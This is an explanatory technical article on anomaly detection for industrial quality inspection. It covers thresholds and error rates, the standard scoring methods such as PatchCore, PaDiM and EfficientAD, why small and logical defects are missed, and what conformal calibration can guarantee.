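# Anomaly detection for industrial quality control: what standard methods can and cannot guarantee when product safety depends on them

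## Factory inspection and the decision to release a product

In a factory, anomaly detection means inspecting products with software trained only on images of good ones. A camera photographs each part, the software scores how different it looks from the good ones, and the line rejects or sets aside any part with too high a score. Researchers and manufacturers have tried this on circuit boards, pills, aero-engine blades and the printed housings of electric shavers.

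Much of this work is end-of-line inspection, the last check on a product, or on one stage of its manufacture, before it moves on to the customer or the next process step. The decision to let it move on is called its *release*. Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, describe one such inspection machine, which stands between the filling and packaging equipment of a pharmaceutical line. It grips a strip of five liquid-filled plastic vials, moves it in an arc, photographs it, and has half a second before the next set of pictures.

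Inspectors still do many of these final checks by eye. They work slowly, get tired, and disagree with one another. Conventional machine vision is more consistent, but engineers have to write its measuring rules by hand for a specific product and camera, and the rules seldom work for others.

### Why the software learns from good parts

An ordinary image classifier learns from examples of both good and defective parts, but a well-run factory has very few defective ones. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* that they are scarcest at the end of the line, because earlier checks have already removed most of them. The *defect rate*, the share of manufactured parts that are defective, easily falls below 1% in mass production, and manufacturers often state it in parts per million (ppm).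 Labelling is also difficult, since some tests need skilled staff or destroy the part. A factory can damage good parts on purpose to get more examples, but the damage may not resemble the defects its process produces, and nobody can imitate a type of defect that has not yet occurred.

The shortage of defect images affects large companies too. Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues worked with Philips on print defects on shaver housings in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026). They had ten photographs of fingerprints, ten of smudged print and thirty of interrupted print to train a generator of artificial defect images. They tested their defect classifier on 24 real images, so each mistake changed its accuracy by about four percentage points.

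The usual solution is to train on good parts only. Researchers mostly call this "unsupervised" learning, but Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) reject that label as misleading in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* and propose *one-class training* instead. Their term is better because someone has to pick out the good parts before training can start.

Examples of defects are not always so scarce, though. The car-parts supplier Valeo collected 2,000 images of real defects in more than 20 subclasses, and *Supervised Anomaly Detection for Complex Industrial Images* (Baitieva, Hurych and colleagues, 2024) released them as a public dataset. Even a few dozen examples may change the choice of method. In the simulations of Wheat and colleagues, methods that use no labels did best with fewer than 20 faulty examples, while methods that learn from labelled faults improved sharply at around 30 to 50. Those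 simulations used abstract data with two or ten features, so the crossover point could be different for photographs.

Sales material also makes the number of good parts needed for one-class training seem more settled than it is. The vial inspection system learned from 782 strips, each photographed many times. By contrast, Ubergizmo's *Factory AI That Learns From Good Parts, Not Defect Photos* (2026) reports a claim by the vendor A.I.MATICS that three to five good parts are enough to set up its system for electronics. That claim does not show how often the system is wrong.

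### The threshold and the two errors

The software gives each image a number, the *anomaly score*. Engineers choose a *threshold*, and the line rejects a part or sends it for review when its score is above the threshold. The line can err by rejecting a good part or sending it for review, which wastes the part or a reviewer's time. It can also err by passing a defective part, which is called an *escape* if it leaves the factory or the process step.

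Two rates describe how often the line gets each kind of part right or wrong:

- The *false-reject rate* is the share of good parts whose score exceeds the threshold.
- The *detection rate* is the share of defective parts whose score exceeds the threshold.

Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a factory cannot choose them separately for a given piece of software. Each threshold gives one pair of rates, called the *operating point*. Engineers commonly set the threshold using a *calibration set* of good parts that they keep out of training. If they have 1,000 such parts and put the threshold where ten of them score above it, they can expect a false-reject rate of about 1%, as long as production keeps looking the same. A later change in lighting, camera or material is a *distribution shift*, and it can change both rates even if the threshold stays the same.

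Research papers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means guessing. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a factory needs one to run a line.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many defects at a given threshold. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) reports results at a threshold intended to keep the false-reject rate at or below 10%. One detector had a mean AUROC of 0.974, where 1 is perfect, but caught 70.7% of small point-like defects. Across runs with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a computation), its AUROC varied by about 0.006, while its detection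 rate ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

### Anomalies and defects

An *anomaly* is an image, or a region of one, that differs from what the software learned from good parts. A *defect* is a departure from the product's specification. The factory needs to find defects, but the software detects anomalies, so it can flag parts that meet the specification and miss parts that don't.

Mao, Fulir and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential PatchCore*, trained a standard method on clean aluminium plates and then tested it on plates with dents, bumps and scratches as well as water stains, fingerprints and stickers. It found nearly all the real damage, including 99.0% of the scratches. It also flagged 75.9% of the water stains, 93.8% of the fingerprints and every sticker, although a plate with a water stain is good once wiped. These false-alarm figures are somewhat inflated, because a single flagged pixel counted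 as a detection and some flagged areas may have spilled over from a neighbouring dent.

Software trained to accept stains tends to miss some shallow damage too, because the two look alike. In a comparison of two sets of computer-generated training images, the set that included stained plates reduced the share of water stains flagged from 52.5% to 37.9%, but it also reduced the share of scratches detected from 97.5% to 95.0%.

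Mao and colleagues observe that the customer who commissions the inspection system defines what a defect is, so the image alone cannot determine which marks matter. They treat fingerprints as dirt, but on the Philips shaver housings, fingerprints are one of the defect types the system has to catch.

Molten metal traps gas and shrinks as it sets, so a casting can contain pores, cavities and cracks under a flawless surface. In a structural component, even a minor internal defect may lead to a crack in service or an early failure that nobody notices in time, according to *Automated Defect Recognition of Castings defects using Neural Networks* (2022). A photograph of such a casting looks like a photograph of a good one, so its anomaly score is low. Changing the threshold or using a better model will not help, because the photograph contains no information about the defect. X-ray inspection can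 make an internal crack visible, and the same kind of software can then search the X-ray image for it.

Some visible defects are still hard to score. *Structural defects* are local damage, such as a crack or a pit on the surface. *Logical defects* are wrong or missing parts, such as a connector of the wrong type or a missing screw. Every region of an image with a logical defect may look normal by itself, so the software has to represent what belongs where to find the defect.

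### A million parts

Suppose a factory makes a million parts and 100 of them are defective, a defect rate of 100 ppm. The software has a false-reject rate of 1%. The table compares two detection rates.

| Per million parts, 100 of them defective | 98% detection rate | 70% detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts rejected | 98 | 70 |
| Defective parts that escape | 2 | 30 |
| Good parts rejected | 9,999 | 9,999 |
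| Share of rejects that are defective | 0.97% | 0.70% |

Even the better system rejects about 10,000 good parts to catch 98 bad ones, so only about 1% of its rejects are defective. The defective share of the rejects is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the defect rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-reject rate. Because *p* is so small here, (1 − *p*)*f* is much larger than *pd*. For half the rejects to be defective, the false-reject rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundredth of what it is here.

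The number of defective parts that escape detection is the number of parts times the defect rate *p* times the fraction of defects missed (1 − *d*), so it depends on the defect rate as much as on the software. If a worn tool raises the defect rate tenfold, the system that detects 98% of defects lets through 20 defective parts instead of 2.

The second column has fifteen times as many escapes as the first, but staff on the production line would see almost no sign of the difference. The first system rejects 10,097 parts and the second 10,069. The number of false rejects varies by chance by about a hundred from one million parts to the next, so a difference of 28 is too small to notice. Staff who examine every reject would find 98 defective parts with the first system and 70 with the second, but they would not know that the million parts included 100 defective ones.

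### What happens after a miss

What those 2 or 30 parts lead to depends on the job that the factory gives the software.

In the most modest arrangement, the software sorts parts for human review. Parts with low anomaly scores go on, and people inspect the rest. Baitieva and colleagues judge detectors partly by the share of good parts that the software can clear without human review while missing 2% of the bad ones. The Philips design works similarly. It accepts a housing with a low score as free of defects, passes a flagged one to a classifier that names the type of defect, and sends doubtful cases to a person. Nobody looks at the parts below the threshold, so a defect the software misses goes through however good the reviewers are. Reviewers can only release good parts that the software wrongly flagged, or mistakenly pass bad ones that it had caught.

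Bougaham, El Adoui and colleagues (2022), in *Composite Score for Anomaly Detection in Imbalanced Real-World Industrial Dataset*, studied a maker of circuit boards for automatic car gearboxes, where an older image-comparison system raised many false alarms and operators made the final decision. The false alarms took up about eight seconds per board on average. Operators also got used to overruling the system, and cleared around 83 defective boards per million that it had correctly flagged. Later tests on that line catch such boards, but repairing or scrapping them then costs more. In the example above, a reviewer would see about a hundred good parts for every defective one, and could easily form the same habit.

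The software can also serve as a second check alongside another inspection that examines every part. A defective part that the software misses then escapes only if the other inspection misses it too. If the software misses 30 defective parts and the other inspection catches 80% of them, 6 escape. The 6 is correct only if the other inspection does as well on those 30 as on defects in general, which is doubtful when both examine the same surface. A scratch too faint for the camera may also be too faint for a tired inspector, and neither will find an internal crack. An X-ray or a leak test adds more protection because it fails for different reasons. Wheat and colleagues note that a factory with a reliable later check can give more weight to reducing false rejects, but that reducing misses should take priority when the product leaves directly after screening.

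When software alone decides whether to release a product, every defective product it misses leaves the factory. Factories that release products this way tend to use strict rejection rules. For the vial strips, each inspection covers 60 image regions, and one suspicious region is enough to reject the whole strip. Ferrari and colleagues accept that this rule reduces missed defects but increases false rejects, and they had to retune their thresholds because of it. If each region of a good strip had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, nearly 6% of good strips would be rejected.

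### When a miss can injure someone

For most products, a defect that escapes inspection costs money. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) puts carmakers' warranty claims at $51 billion in 2023 and attributes them to such defects. Escaped defects account for only part of that sum, because warranties also pay for design faults that no inspection of individual parts would have stopped, but the figure gives an idea of the scale.

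An inspection is safety-relevant when the defects it looks for can injure someone and nothing after it is likely to reveal them in time. (The law has its own definitions of a safety component.) The same error, missing a defect, can annoy a customer if the defect is a paint bubble or put them in hospital if it is dangerous bacteria in food.

A driver may learn of a defective brake part only when the car does not stop. Stoddard (2026), in *GM issues recalls for more than 80K vehicles over potential brake failure*, reports a recall over possible braking and steering faults. A pinhole in the seal of a sterile package lets microbes in, and the nurse who opens it has no way to tell. A particle in an injectable drug enters the patient with the liquid, and inspection has to distinguish it from a harmless air bubble, which looks and moves much the same. Battery cells combine several of these difficulties,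 because contamination or a misplaced layer inside a sealed cell can cause a short circuit and a fire months after sale. Johnson (2026), in *Volkswagen recalls nearly 73,000 EVs due to faulty batteries*, reports that the company will limit the cars' charging until it has a remedy.

Recalls can stem from bad design as well as from bad parts, and inspection guards only against bad parts. A small recall can also be serious. *Hyundai Tells Torque News It Will Replace Every Battery Pack* (Washington, 2026) describes a recall of six cars, whose owners are to charge them to no more than 80% and park them outside until dealers have installed new batteries.

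## How the standard methods score an image

Nearly all the standard methods begin by turning a photograph into lists of numbers. They usually do this with a neural network already trained to sort the everyday photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, into categories such as dog breeds and types of furniture. The network turns a picture of a part into a grid of *descriptors*. Each descriptor is a list of hundreds of numbers that summarise the edges, colours and textures in the area around one spot, called a *patch*. Most methods leave the network unchanged, or *frozen*. They differ in what they keep from the descriptors of good parts and in how they compare a new part with it.

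All these methods are limited by their reliance on descriptors learned from ImageNet, which contains few castings or ampoules. No calculation on a patch's descriptor can find a defect that leaves the descriptor unchanged. In *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) avoid the network's deepest layers because those are the most specialised in ImageNet's categories, and they acknowledge that their method works only to the extent that the descriptors suit the product. *PatchFlow* (2026) also identifies the difference between the pretraining photographs and factory images as a limit on accuracy.

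### Distance to the nearest good patch

PatchCore, the method that Roth and colleagues introduced, stores descriptors from good parts in a *memory bank*. For each patch of a new image, it finds the most similar stored descriptor and measures the distance to it. The largest of these distances becomes the score of the image:

*s* = max over patches *u* of [ min over stored descriptors *m* of ‖*u* − *m*‖ ]

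Here ‖*u* − *m*‖ is the straight-line distance between *u* and *m*. Real descriptors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to work an example by hand. Suppose the memory bank holds (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1).

- A test patch at (0.9, 0.1) is 0.91 from (0,0), 1.27 from (0,1) and 0.14 from (1,0). Its score is the smallest of these, 0.14.
- A test patch at (2,2) is 2.83 from (0,0) and 2.24 from each of the others, so its score is 2.24.

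An image that contains both patches scores 2.24. Adding a thousand perfect patches would not change that score, but it would bring an average over all patches close to zero.

The full method then multiplies this distance by a factor between 0 and 1:

*w* = 1 − exp(‖*u* − *m*\*‖) / Σ exp(‖*u* − *m*‖)

In this formula, *m*\* is the stored descriptor nearest to the worst patch *u*, and the sum runs over the stored descriptors closest to *m*\*. The factor is larger when those neighbours lie far from the test patch, which happens when *m*\* is a rare kind of good patch. If all three descriptors in the example count as neighbours, the factor is 0.74 and the final score is 1.65. Some versions of PatchCore use squared distances, which turn 0.14 and 2.24 into 0.02 and 5, so an engineer who switches between these versions has to set the threshold again.

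With the default network and an image of 224 × 224 pixels, PatchCore gets a grid of 28 × 28 patches, so 240 good images yield about 188,000 descriptors. Roth and colleagues keep between 1% and 25% of these in the memory bank. They repeatedly add the descriptor that lies farthest from those already chosen, which preserves rare kinds of good patch that a random sample would often lose. But if someone has mistakenly put a defective part among the good ones, this procedure is likely to keep the defect's descriptor too, because it lies far from the rest. Later parts with the same defect will then closely match a descriptor in the bank.

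PatchCore relies on every good patch having a descriptor close to one in its memory bank, and every defect having a descriptor far from all of them. Adding descriptors from more good images can shorten a patch's distance to its nearest stored descriptor but never lengthen it. This helps bring good patches close to the bank, but it can also lower a defect's score.

### Gaussian models and the Mahalanobis distance

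Straight-line distance treats every direction alike, but some combinations of numbers vary a lot among good parts and others hardly at all. Defard, Setkov and colleagues (2020), in *PaDiM*, take this into account. For each position in the grid, they compute the mean descriptor μ of the good parts and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. A new descriptor *x* at that position gets its Mahalanobis distance as a score:

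*M*(*x*) = √( (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ) )

The image's score is again the highest score at any position. Suppose a descriptor has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Patches with descriptors (1,1) and (1,−1) are both at a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second is larger because, in good parts, the two numbers often rise together, and one almost never rises while the other falls.

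Estimating Σ may take more data than a factory has. One version of PaDiM uses descriptors of 448 numbers, while each product in MVTec AD, a widely used public benchmark, has roughly 240 good images. With so few examples, the good parts show no variation in some directions, so Σ has no inverse. Defard and colleagues solve this by adding 0.01 to each number on the diagonal of Σ. In those directions, the score is then ten times the deviation for every product, a factor set by the constant the engineer chose rather than by how much good parts vary.

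PaDiM also requires parts to lie in the same place in every image, because it fits a separate Gaussian at each position. If a part is slightly rotated, PaDiM compares its edge with patches of background. PatchCore is more tolerant because a patch can match a stored descriptor from anywhere in the image. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026) combines the two ideas for inspecting ampoules and vials. The method estimates one covariance matrix from all patches, uses it to rescale the descriptors, and searches a memory bank as PatchCore does. Distances between the rescaled descriptors are exactly the Mahalanobis distances between the original descriptors.

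PaDiM also assumes that the descriptors of good parts at each position follow a single Gaussian distribution. Suppose good parts come in a matt and a glossy finish, and one number in the descriptor is −3 for matt parts and +3 for glossy ones. With equal numbers of both, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3. Good parts of either finish then score 1, while a part at 0, which resembles neither, gets the best possible score, 0. A memory bank would score that part 3.

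### Normalizing flows

A *normalizing flow* can model good parts that form several clouds. It is a neural network that converts each descriptor *x* into another list of numbers, *u*, in a way that can be run backwards. Training adjusts the network until the converted descriptors of good parts follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the flow gives to *x*:

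*s*(*x*) = −log *p*(*x*) = ½‖*u*‖² − log |det *J*| + constant

The matrix *J* describes how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around *x*, and the term containing it corrects the density for this change in volume. If the flow only shifts and rescales the descriptors, the score reduces to half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. *CFLOW-AD* (Gudovskiy, Ishizaka and Kozuka, 2021) derives this relationship and points out that the Mahalanobis distance fits only a Gaussian, while a flow can fit other distributions.

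CFLOW-AD runs separate flows on descriptors from several layers of the pretrained network and gives each flow a code for the patch's position. It then adds the resulting probabilities into one map. *FastFlow* (2021) explains that the earlier flow method DifferNet estimated a probability for the image but could not locate a defect precisely because it flattened the grid of features.

The usual versions of CFLOW-AD and FastFlow rely on pretrained models, although *Leveraging Unsupervised Learning for Cost-Effective Visual Anomaly Detection* (2024) mistakenly describes both methods as working without them. Gudovskiy and colleagues use a network pretrained on ImageNet for CFLOW-AD, and the version of FastFlow that other researchers commonly test uses one too. Gudovskiy and colleagues also cite evidence that generative models applied directly to images tend to pick up low-level correlations and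 miss what the image shows.

Flow-based detection relies on the assumption that defects have a low probability under the learned distribution. Training does not directly constrain the probability in regions without good parts, so a flexible flow can still give a defect a high probability.

### Teachers and students

Teacher-student methods use two networks. The *teacher* is the pretrained network, which stays frozen. The *student* is trained only on good parts to reproduce the teacher's descriptors. On a defective part, the student's descriptors should differ from the teacher's, and the size of the difference is the score.

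The weak point is that the student may imitate the teacher well on defects too. Deng and Li (2022), in *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding*, attribute this to giving the student a similar design and the same input as the teacher. In their method, *reverse distillation*, the student never receives the image. The teacher's descriptors pass through a narrow bottleneck, and the student has to rebuild the originals from the compressed version. Since the bottleneck learned to carry only what good parts require, details of a defect should get lost on the way. For teacher descriptor *t* and student descriptor *r* at the same place, the score is

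1 − (*t* · *r*) / (‖*t*‖ ‖*r*‖)

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Deng and Li enlarge the score maps from several layers to the size of the image, add them, smooth the result and take its maximum.

*EfficientAD* (Batzner, Heckler and König, 2023) gives the teacher and student the same design and input, and changes the training instead. It scores a patch by the average squared difference between their two descriptors. The paper reports that training on more good images can make detection worse, because the student also gets better at imitating the teacher on defects. To prevent this, EfficientAD uses only the largest 0.1% of the squared differences in each training step. It also shows the student random ImageNet photographs and penalises any nonzero output on them.

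### Classifiers trained on synthetic defects

The methods described so far use no examples of defects. Another family of methods creates such examples by damaging images of good parts, then trains a classifier to distinguish the damaged images from undamaged ones.

*DRÆM* (Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj, 2021) grew out of an older approach called *reconstruction*. An *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, trains on images of good parts, and the score is the difference between an image and its rebuilt copy. The approach relies on the autoencoder failing to rebuild defects, but Cui, Liu and Lian (2022) report in *A Survey on Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Industrial Images* that it often rebuilds them quite well, which makes the difference small. DRÆM pastes textures from unrelated photographs onto images of good parts, in random cloud-like shapes.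 One network learns to restore the undamaged part, and a second learns to mark the damage by comparing the damaged image with its restoration. The second network's smoothed output is the anomaly map, and the map's maximum is the score.

GLASS, by Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Anomaly Synthesis Strategy with Gradient Ascent for Industrial Anomaly Detection*, makes synthetic defects in two ways. It overlays semi-transparent textures on the image, and it also alters the descriptors of good patches directly:

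1. It adds a little random noise to a good descriptor.
2. It moves the result in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, which is where the classifier is most inclined to call it good.
3. It limits the total distance from the original descriptor, by default to between 1 and 2 units, so that the synthetic defect is close to the good parts but not among them.

The classifier learns to output 0 for good patches and 1 for synthetic defects. The score for a new image is the classifier's highest output over all the image's patches.

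Detection then depends on whether real defects fall on the same side of the classifier's boundary as the synthetic ones. Zavrtanik (2022), in *DSR*, found that DRÆM can overfit to the look of its pasted textures, and proposed creating the damage among the descriptors to prevent this. Deng and Li make a similar criticism of CutPaste, which cuts pieces out of good images and pastes them elsewhere. They say it learns to find sharp edges and disturbed texture, but misses large defects and changes in overall structure. Chen and colleagues report that GLASS does well on faint defects, but they made one of their two test sets with the same overlay formula they use in training, so that set tests how well GLASS recognises the kind of damage it was trained on. Their other set is better evidence because it contains faint real defects, which five people picked out.

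### What large pretrained models changed

Newer networks have learned from far more images than ImageNet contains. One of them, Meta's DINOv2, learned from photographs without category labels, and its developers intended its descriptors for use without further training. An engineer only has to photograph a few good parts and store their descriptors in a memory bank, and can then score new parts by their distance to the nearest stored descriptors, as PatchCore does. The method also shares PatchCore's assumption that good patches lie near the stored ones and defects lie far away.

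Other methods keep DINO frozen but train something on top of it. One example is INP-Former, which Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retested with the released code in *Reproducing INP-Former*. It summarises each test image in six typical descriptors, called *prototypes*, instead of using a memory bank. A trained network then tries to rebuild the image's descriptors from the prototypes, and patches that it rebuilds badly get a high score. This assumes that most of the part shown in the image is good. If a discoloration covers the whole surface, one of the prototypes may well represent it, and the network can then rebuild the discoloured patches. A single INP-Former model can handle many products, whereas most older methods need one model for each.

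*Vision-language models* connect images with text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, converts both into lists of numbers, and a photograph and a caption that fit each other get similar lists. To inspect a part, an engineer writes one description of a good part and one of a defective part, such as "a photo of a damaged connector". If *a* and *b* are the similarities of the photograph to the good and the defective description, the score is

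*s* = exp(*b*/*T*) / ( exp(*a*/*T*) + exp(*b*/*T*) )

where *T* is a constant, about 0.01 in CLIP. Similarities of 0.24 and 0.26 give a score of 0.88, so a slight difference in wording can change the result considerably. The method needs no photographs of good parts, but it assumes that "damaged" means the same in captions from the internet as in the product's specification. Adding a memory bank from a few good parts reduces this dependence on wording.

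More recent vision-language models answer questions in sentences. An engineer can show the model a few good parts and a new part, explain that water stains are acceptable and that there must be two screws, and ask whether the new part is defective. No other method in common use accepts the specification in words. However, the engineer can adjust a threshold only if the software provides the probability of a "yes" or a numerical rating along with the answer. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, an update can change its answers, and the factory then has to set its threshold again.

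### Why small defects vanish

Many methods first shrink the photograph. The images in MVTec AD are between 700 and 1,024 pixels wide. Defard et al. and Roth et al. reduce them to 256 × 256 pixels and keep only the central 224 × 224.

Shrinking a photograph from 1,024 to 256 pixels wide averages each block of 4 × 4 pixels into one. A scratch that is one pixel wide and 100 grey levels darker than the surface (on the usual scale from 0 to 255) fills a quarter of each block it crosses, so it ends up only 25 levels darker. An equally dark pit that covers a single pixel ends up about 6 levels darker, which ordinary surface texture can easily hide. Industrial cameras often take much larger pictures, which lose more detail when shrunk to the same size.

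Cropping removes a strip of 16 pixels from each edge of the shrunken image, or 23% of its area. A chip on the rim of a part that fills the picture may disappear entirely, and Roth and colleagues found one defect that PatchCore missed for this reason. Cropping hardly lowers scores on MVTec AD, since Batzner and colleagues calculate that 99.9% of the benchmark's defects lie at least partly inside the area that remains. They switched cropping off in their comparisons because defects in a real factory can occur anywhere. INP-Former's released code still removes the same share of the image, by shrinking it to 448 pixels and keeping the central 392.

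The grid of descriptors is coarser still. In PatchCore's default setting, neighbouring descriptors are 8 pixels apart in the shrunken image, or about 32 pixels in a photograph 1,024 pixels wide. PatchCore then averages each descriptor with its eight neighbours, so if a tiny defect changes only one of the nine, the average moves by a ninth as much. The averaging helps with good parts that vary slightly in position, and switching it off would lose that benefit.

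The last step, which reduces the map to a single score, can dilute a small defect again. Deng and Li take the maximum because an average over the image would be unfair to small defects, but they smooth the map first. With their settings, an isolated peak at one point of the finest map keeps only about 14% of its height. For one benchmark, Liang and Osorio Rivera average the highest 1% of pixels in a 256 × 256 map, or 655 pixels. If a defect produces high scores in only 50 of them, it accounts for less than a tenth of the pixels averaged.

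One remedy is to use larger images, or to cut the photograph into tiles and inspect each at full resolution. Roth and colleagues think higher resolution would recover some of the fine defects that PatchCore missed. But it takes more computing time, and the extra patches, like the 60 regions of each vial strip, give every good part more chances to be falsely rejected. If each good patch has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the line rejects 0.8% of good parts with 784 patches and 3.1% with four times as many. To keep the false-reject rate from rising, the factory has to raise the threshold, which reduces the gain in detection.

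### Why logical defects are hard

PatchCore scores each patch separately and then takes the maximum. If every patch has a close match in the memory bank, the score is low, even if those patches never appear together in a good part. Suppose that in the earlier example (1,0) describes a red connector and (0,1) a blue one, and that every good part has one of each. A part with two red connectors has two patches at (1,0). Both match perfectly, so the part scores 0, as a good part would.

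PaDiM can do better because it has a separate model for each position. If the blue connector always sits at the left, a red one there will get a high anomaly score. This fails when good parts vary in layout, because both colours are then normal at each position.

Batzner and colleagues show that descriptors from large pretrained networks respond to distant parts of the image as well as their own patch, so a patch method may detect a logical defect by accident. In their tests, PatchCore's AUROC was 0.76 for logical defects and 0.85 for structural ones.

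EfficientAD handles the two kinds of defect with separate components. It finds local damage by comparing the student's descriptors with the teacher's for patches of 33 × 33 pixels. An autoencoder covers the whole image, compressing it into 64 numbers before predicting the teacher's descriptors. Batzner and colleagues give the example of two connectors that should be joined by one cable, at any height. The autoencoder was trained only on images with one cable, so it fails to reproduce two.

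Autoencoders also blur fine patterns on good parts, which would cause false alarms. EfficientAD therefore trains the student to predict the autoencoder's output as well, including the blur. Each of the student's predictions depends only on a small patch, so a second cable elsewhere does not affect it, and the difference between the student's and the autoencoder's outputs reveals the logical defect. The software uses good images kept out of training to bring the local and global maps to a common scale, then averages them. The highest value in the averaged map is the image's score.

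Compression into 64 numbers also discards precise measurements. Batzner and colleagues say that EfficientAD has difficulty detecting a screw that is two millimetres too long, and they recommend conventional measuring software for such cases. Checking a length against a known tolerance is easy and does not require learning from examples.

The remedies for small and logical defects can conflict. Deng and Li's method had trouble locating misplaced transistors, but improved when they used only its deepest layer or halved the resolution. Both changes let each descriptor cover more of the part, but they also remove fine detail.

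### What "off the shelf" means

A factory can use these methods without programming them itself. Anomalib, an open-source library that Intel started, includes PatchCore, PaDiM, CFLOW-AD, FastFlow, reverse distillation, EfficientAD and DRÆM. It can export trained models to OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running them on modest hardware in the factory. OpenVINO can make models smaller and faster through *quantisation*, which stores their numbers with fewer digits. This can change the anomaly scores slightly, so engineers should set the threshold using the exported model rather than the original.

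The default settings come from research, where labelled defects are available for testing. Batzner and colleagues found that Anomalib's version of FastFlow used the test images to decide when to stop training. The official code for SimpleNet, another method based on synthetic defects, tested the model repeatedly during training and reported the best result. Batzner's team disabled both practices in their comparison because a factory with only good parts cannot copy them. Thresholds can have the same problem. Roth and colleagues counted PatchCore's errors at the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of rejects that are defective and cannot be computed without known defects.

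Default settings may also not suit a different product. INP-Former worked well with six prototypes on two public benchmarks, MVTec AD and VisA, but Liang and Osorio Rivera got better results with a single prototype on a harder benchmark. A factory needs to check the image size, cropping, choice of layers and smoothing for its own parts, because each determines which defects can affect the score.

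Anomalib is free software under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and includes a patent licence from its contributors. The licence does not cover patents that others hold on the underlying method, so a manufacturer has to search for those separately. Pretrained networks and datasets have their own terms. The licence for the MVTec AD images excludes commercial use, and ImageNet offers its images for non-commercial research and education. It is an open legal question whether that restriction extends to a network trained on the images.

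The alternative is a finished product that includes cameras, lighting and support. The A.I.MATICS system, whose vendor says it needs only three to five good parts, combines several cameras and lights with a lens that changes focus electronically. Ubergizmo reports the company's claims that the system detects particles as small as 3 micrometres and that setting it up for a new product takes about four hours instead of 72. Good optics can help considerably with small defects. Ubergizmo advises readers to treat the company's descriptions of its software, "World Model AI" and "in-context learning", as marketing terms rather than proof of a technical advance.

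A system can be set up with only five good parts. PatchCore runs with a single good image, and a vision-language model can run with none. Roth and colleagues measured a mean AUROC for PatchCore of 0.84 with one good image, 0.91 with five and 0.98 with fifty. A newer model may need fewer images to reach the same level, but five parts show only a little of the variation among good ones. If they all come from one batch, they don't show how the next batch of material will look. They are also far too few to set a threshold for a 1% false-reject rate, which takes at least a hundred or so good parts that the system has not trained on.

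## What can be proved from good parts alone

A mathematical guarantee limits how many good parts the line rejects. It depends only on how the scores rank, which is why a threshold for a 1% false-reject rate takes at least 99 calibration parts. It holds for any detector, good or bad, including PatchCore and normalizing flows. There is also a proof that good parts alone cannot support such a guarantee for the detection rate.

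### The conformal p-value

Suppose a factory has *n* good parts in its calibration set and a new part arrives. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the formula for the new part's *conformal p-value*:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (*n* + 1)

If nine calibration parts score 1, 2, …, 9, a new part that scores 8.5 has a p-value of 2/10. A part that scores 12 has a p-value of 1/10, and so does one that scores 1,000, because with *n* calibration parts no p-value can be lower than 1/(*n* + 1). To keep the false-reject rate at or below α, the line rejects every part whose p-value is α or less.

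The proof assumes that a new good part is *exchangeable* with the calibration parts, which means that every ordering of the same *n* + 1 scores is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank. Its p-value is *k*/(*n* + 1) or less only if it is among the *k* highest scores, which has a probability of *k*/(*n* + 1). Ties raise the p-value, so they can only make the line reject fewer parts.

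This proof does not depend on what the scores measure. If the software gave each part a random number, the bound would still hold, and the line would reject defective parts as rarely as good ones. Hennhöfer and colleagues likewise note that the quality of the detector affects how many anomalies it finds but plays no role in the proof.

Engineers have to finish the detector before they calibrate it. If PatchCore's memory bank held every patch of the calibration parts, those parts would all score 0. Almost any new part, however good, would then score higher and get the lowest possible p-value.

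When there are few good parts, keeping some out of training leaves the detector with little to learn from. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe methods that train several detectors, each on a different subset, and score every part with detectors that did not learn from it. These methods use the data better but give weaker guarantees. One option in their software replaces the ranks with a smooth curve fitted to the scores, which can produce arbitrarily small p-values but carries no guarantee. A vendor who quotes a false-reject rate of 0.1% from fifty good parts is relying on a similar guess about scores higher than any in its data.

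### The average and the threshold in use

On the line, the rule reduces to a threshold. With 1,000 calibration parts and a target of 1%, the line rejects any part that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score, because at most nine calibration scores are then as high as its own.

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the factory might have drawn. The factory draws only one, and may then use its threshold for a million parts. If that set happens to contain few unusual good parts, the threshold will be too low, and the line will reject too many good parts for as long as that threshold is in use. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes a company in this position, for which a guarantee that holds on average across companies with different calibration sets may be little comfort.

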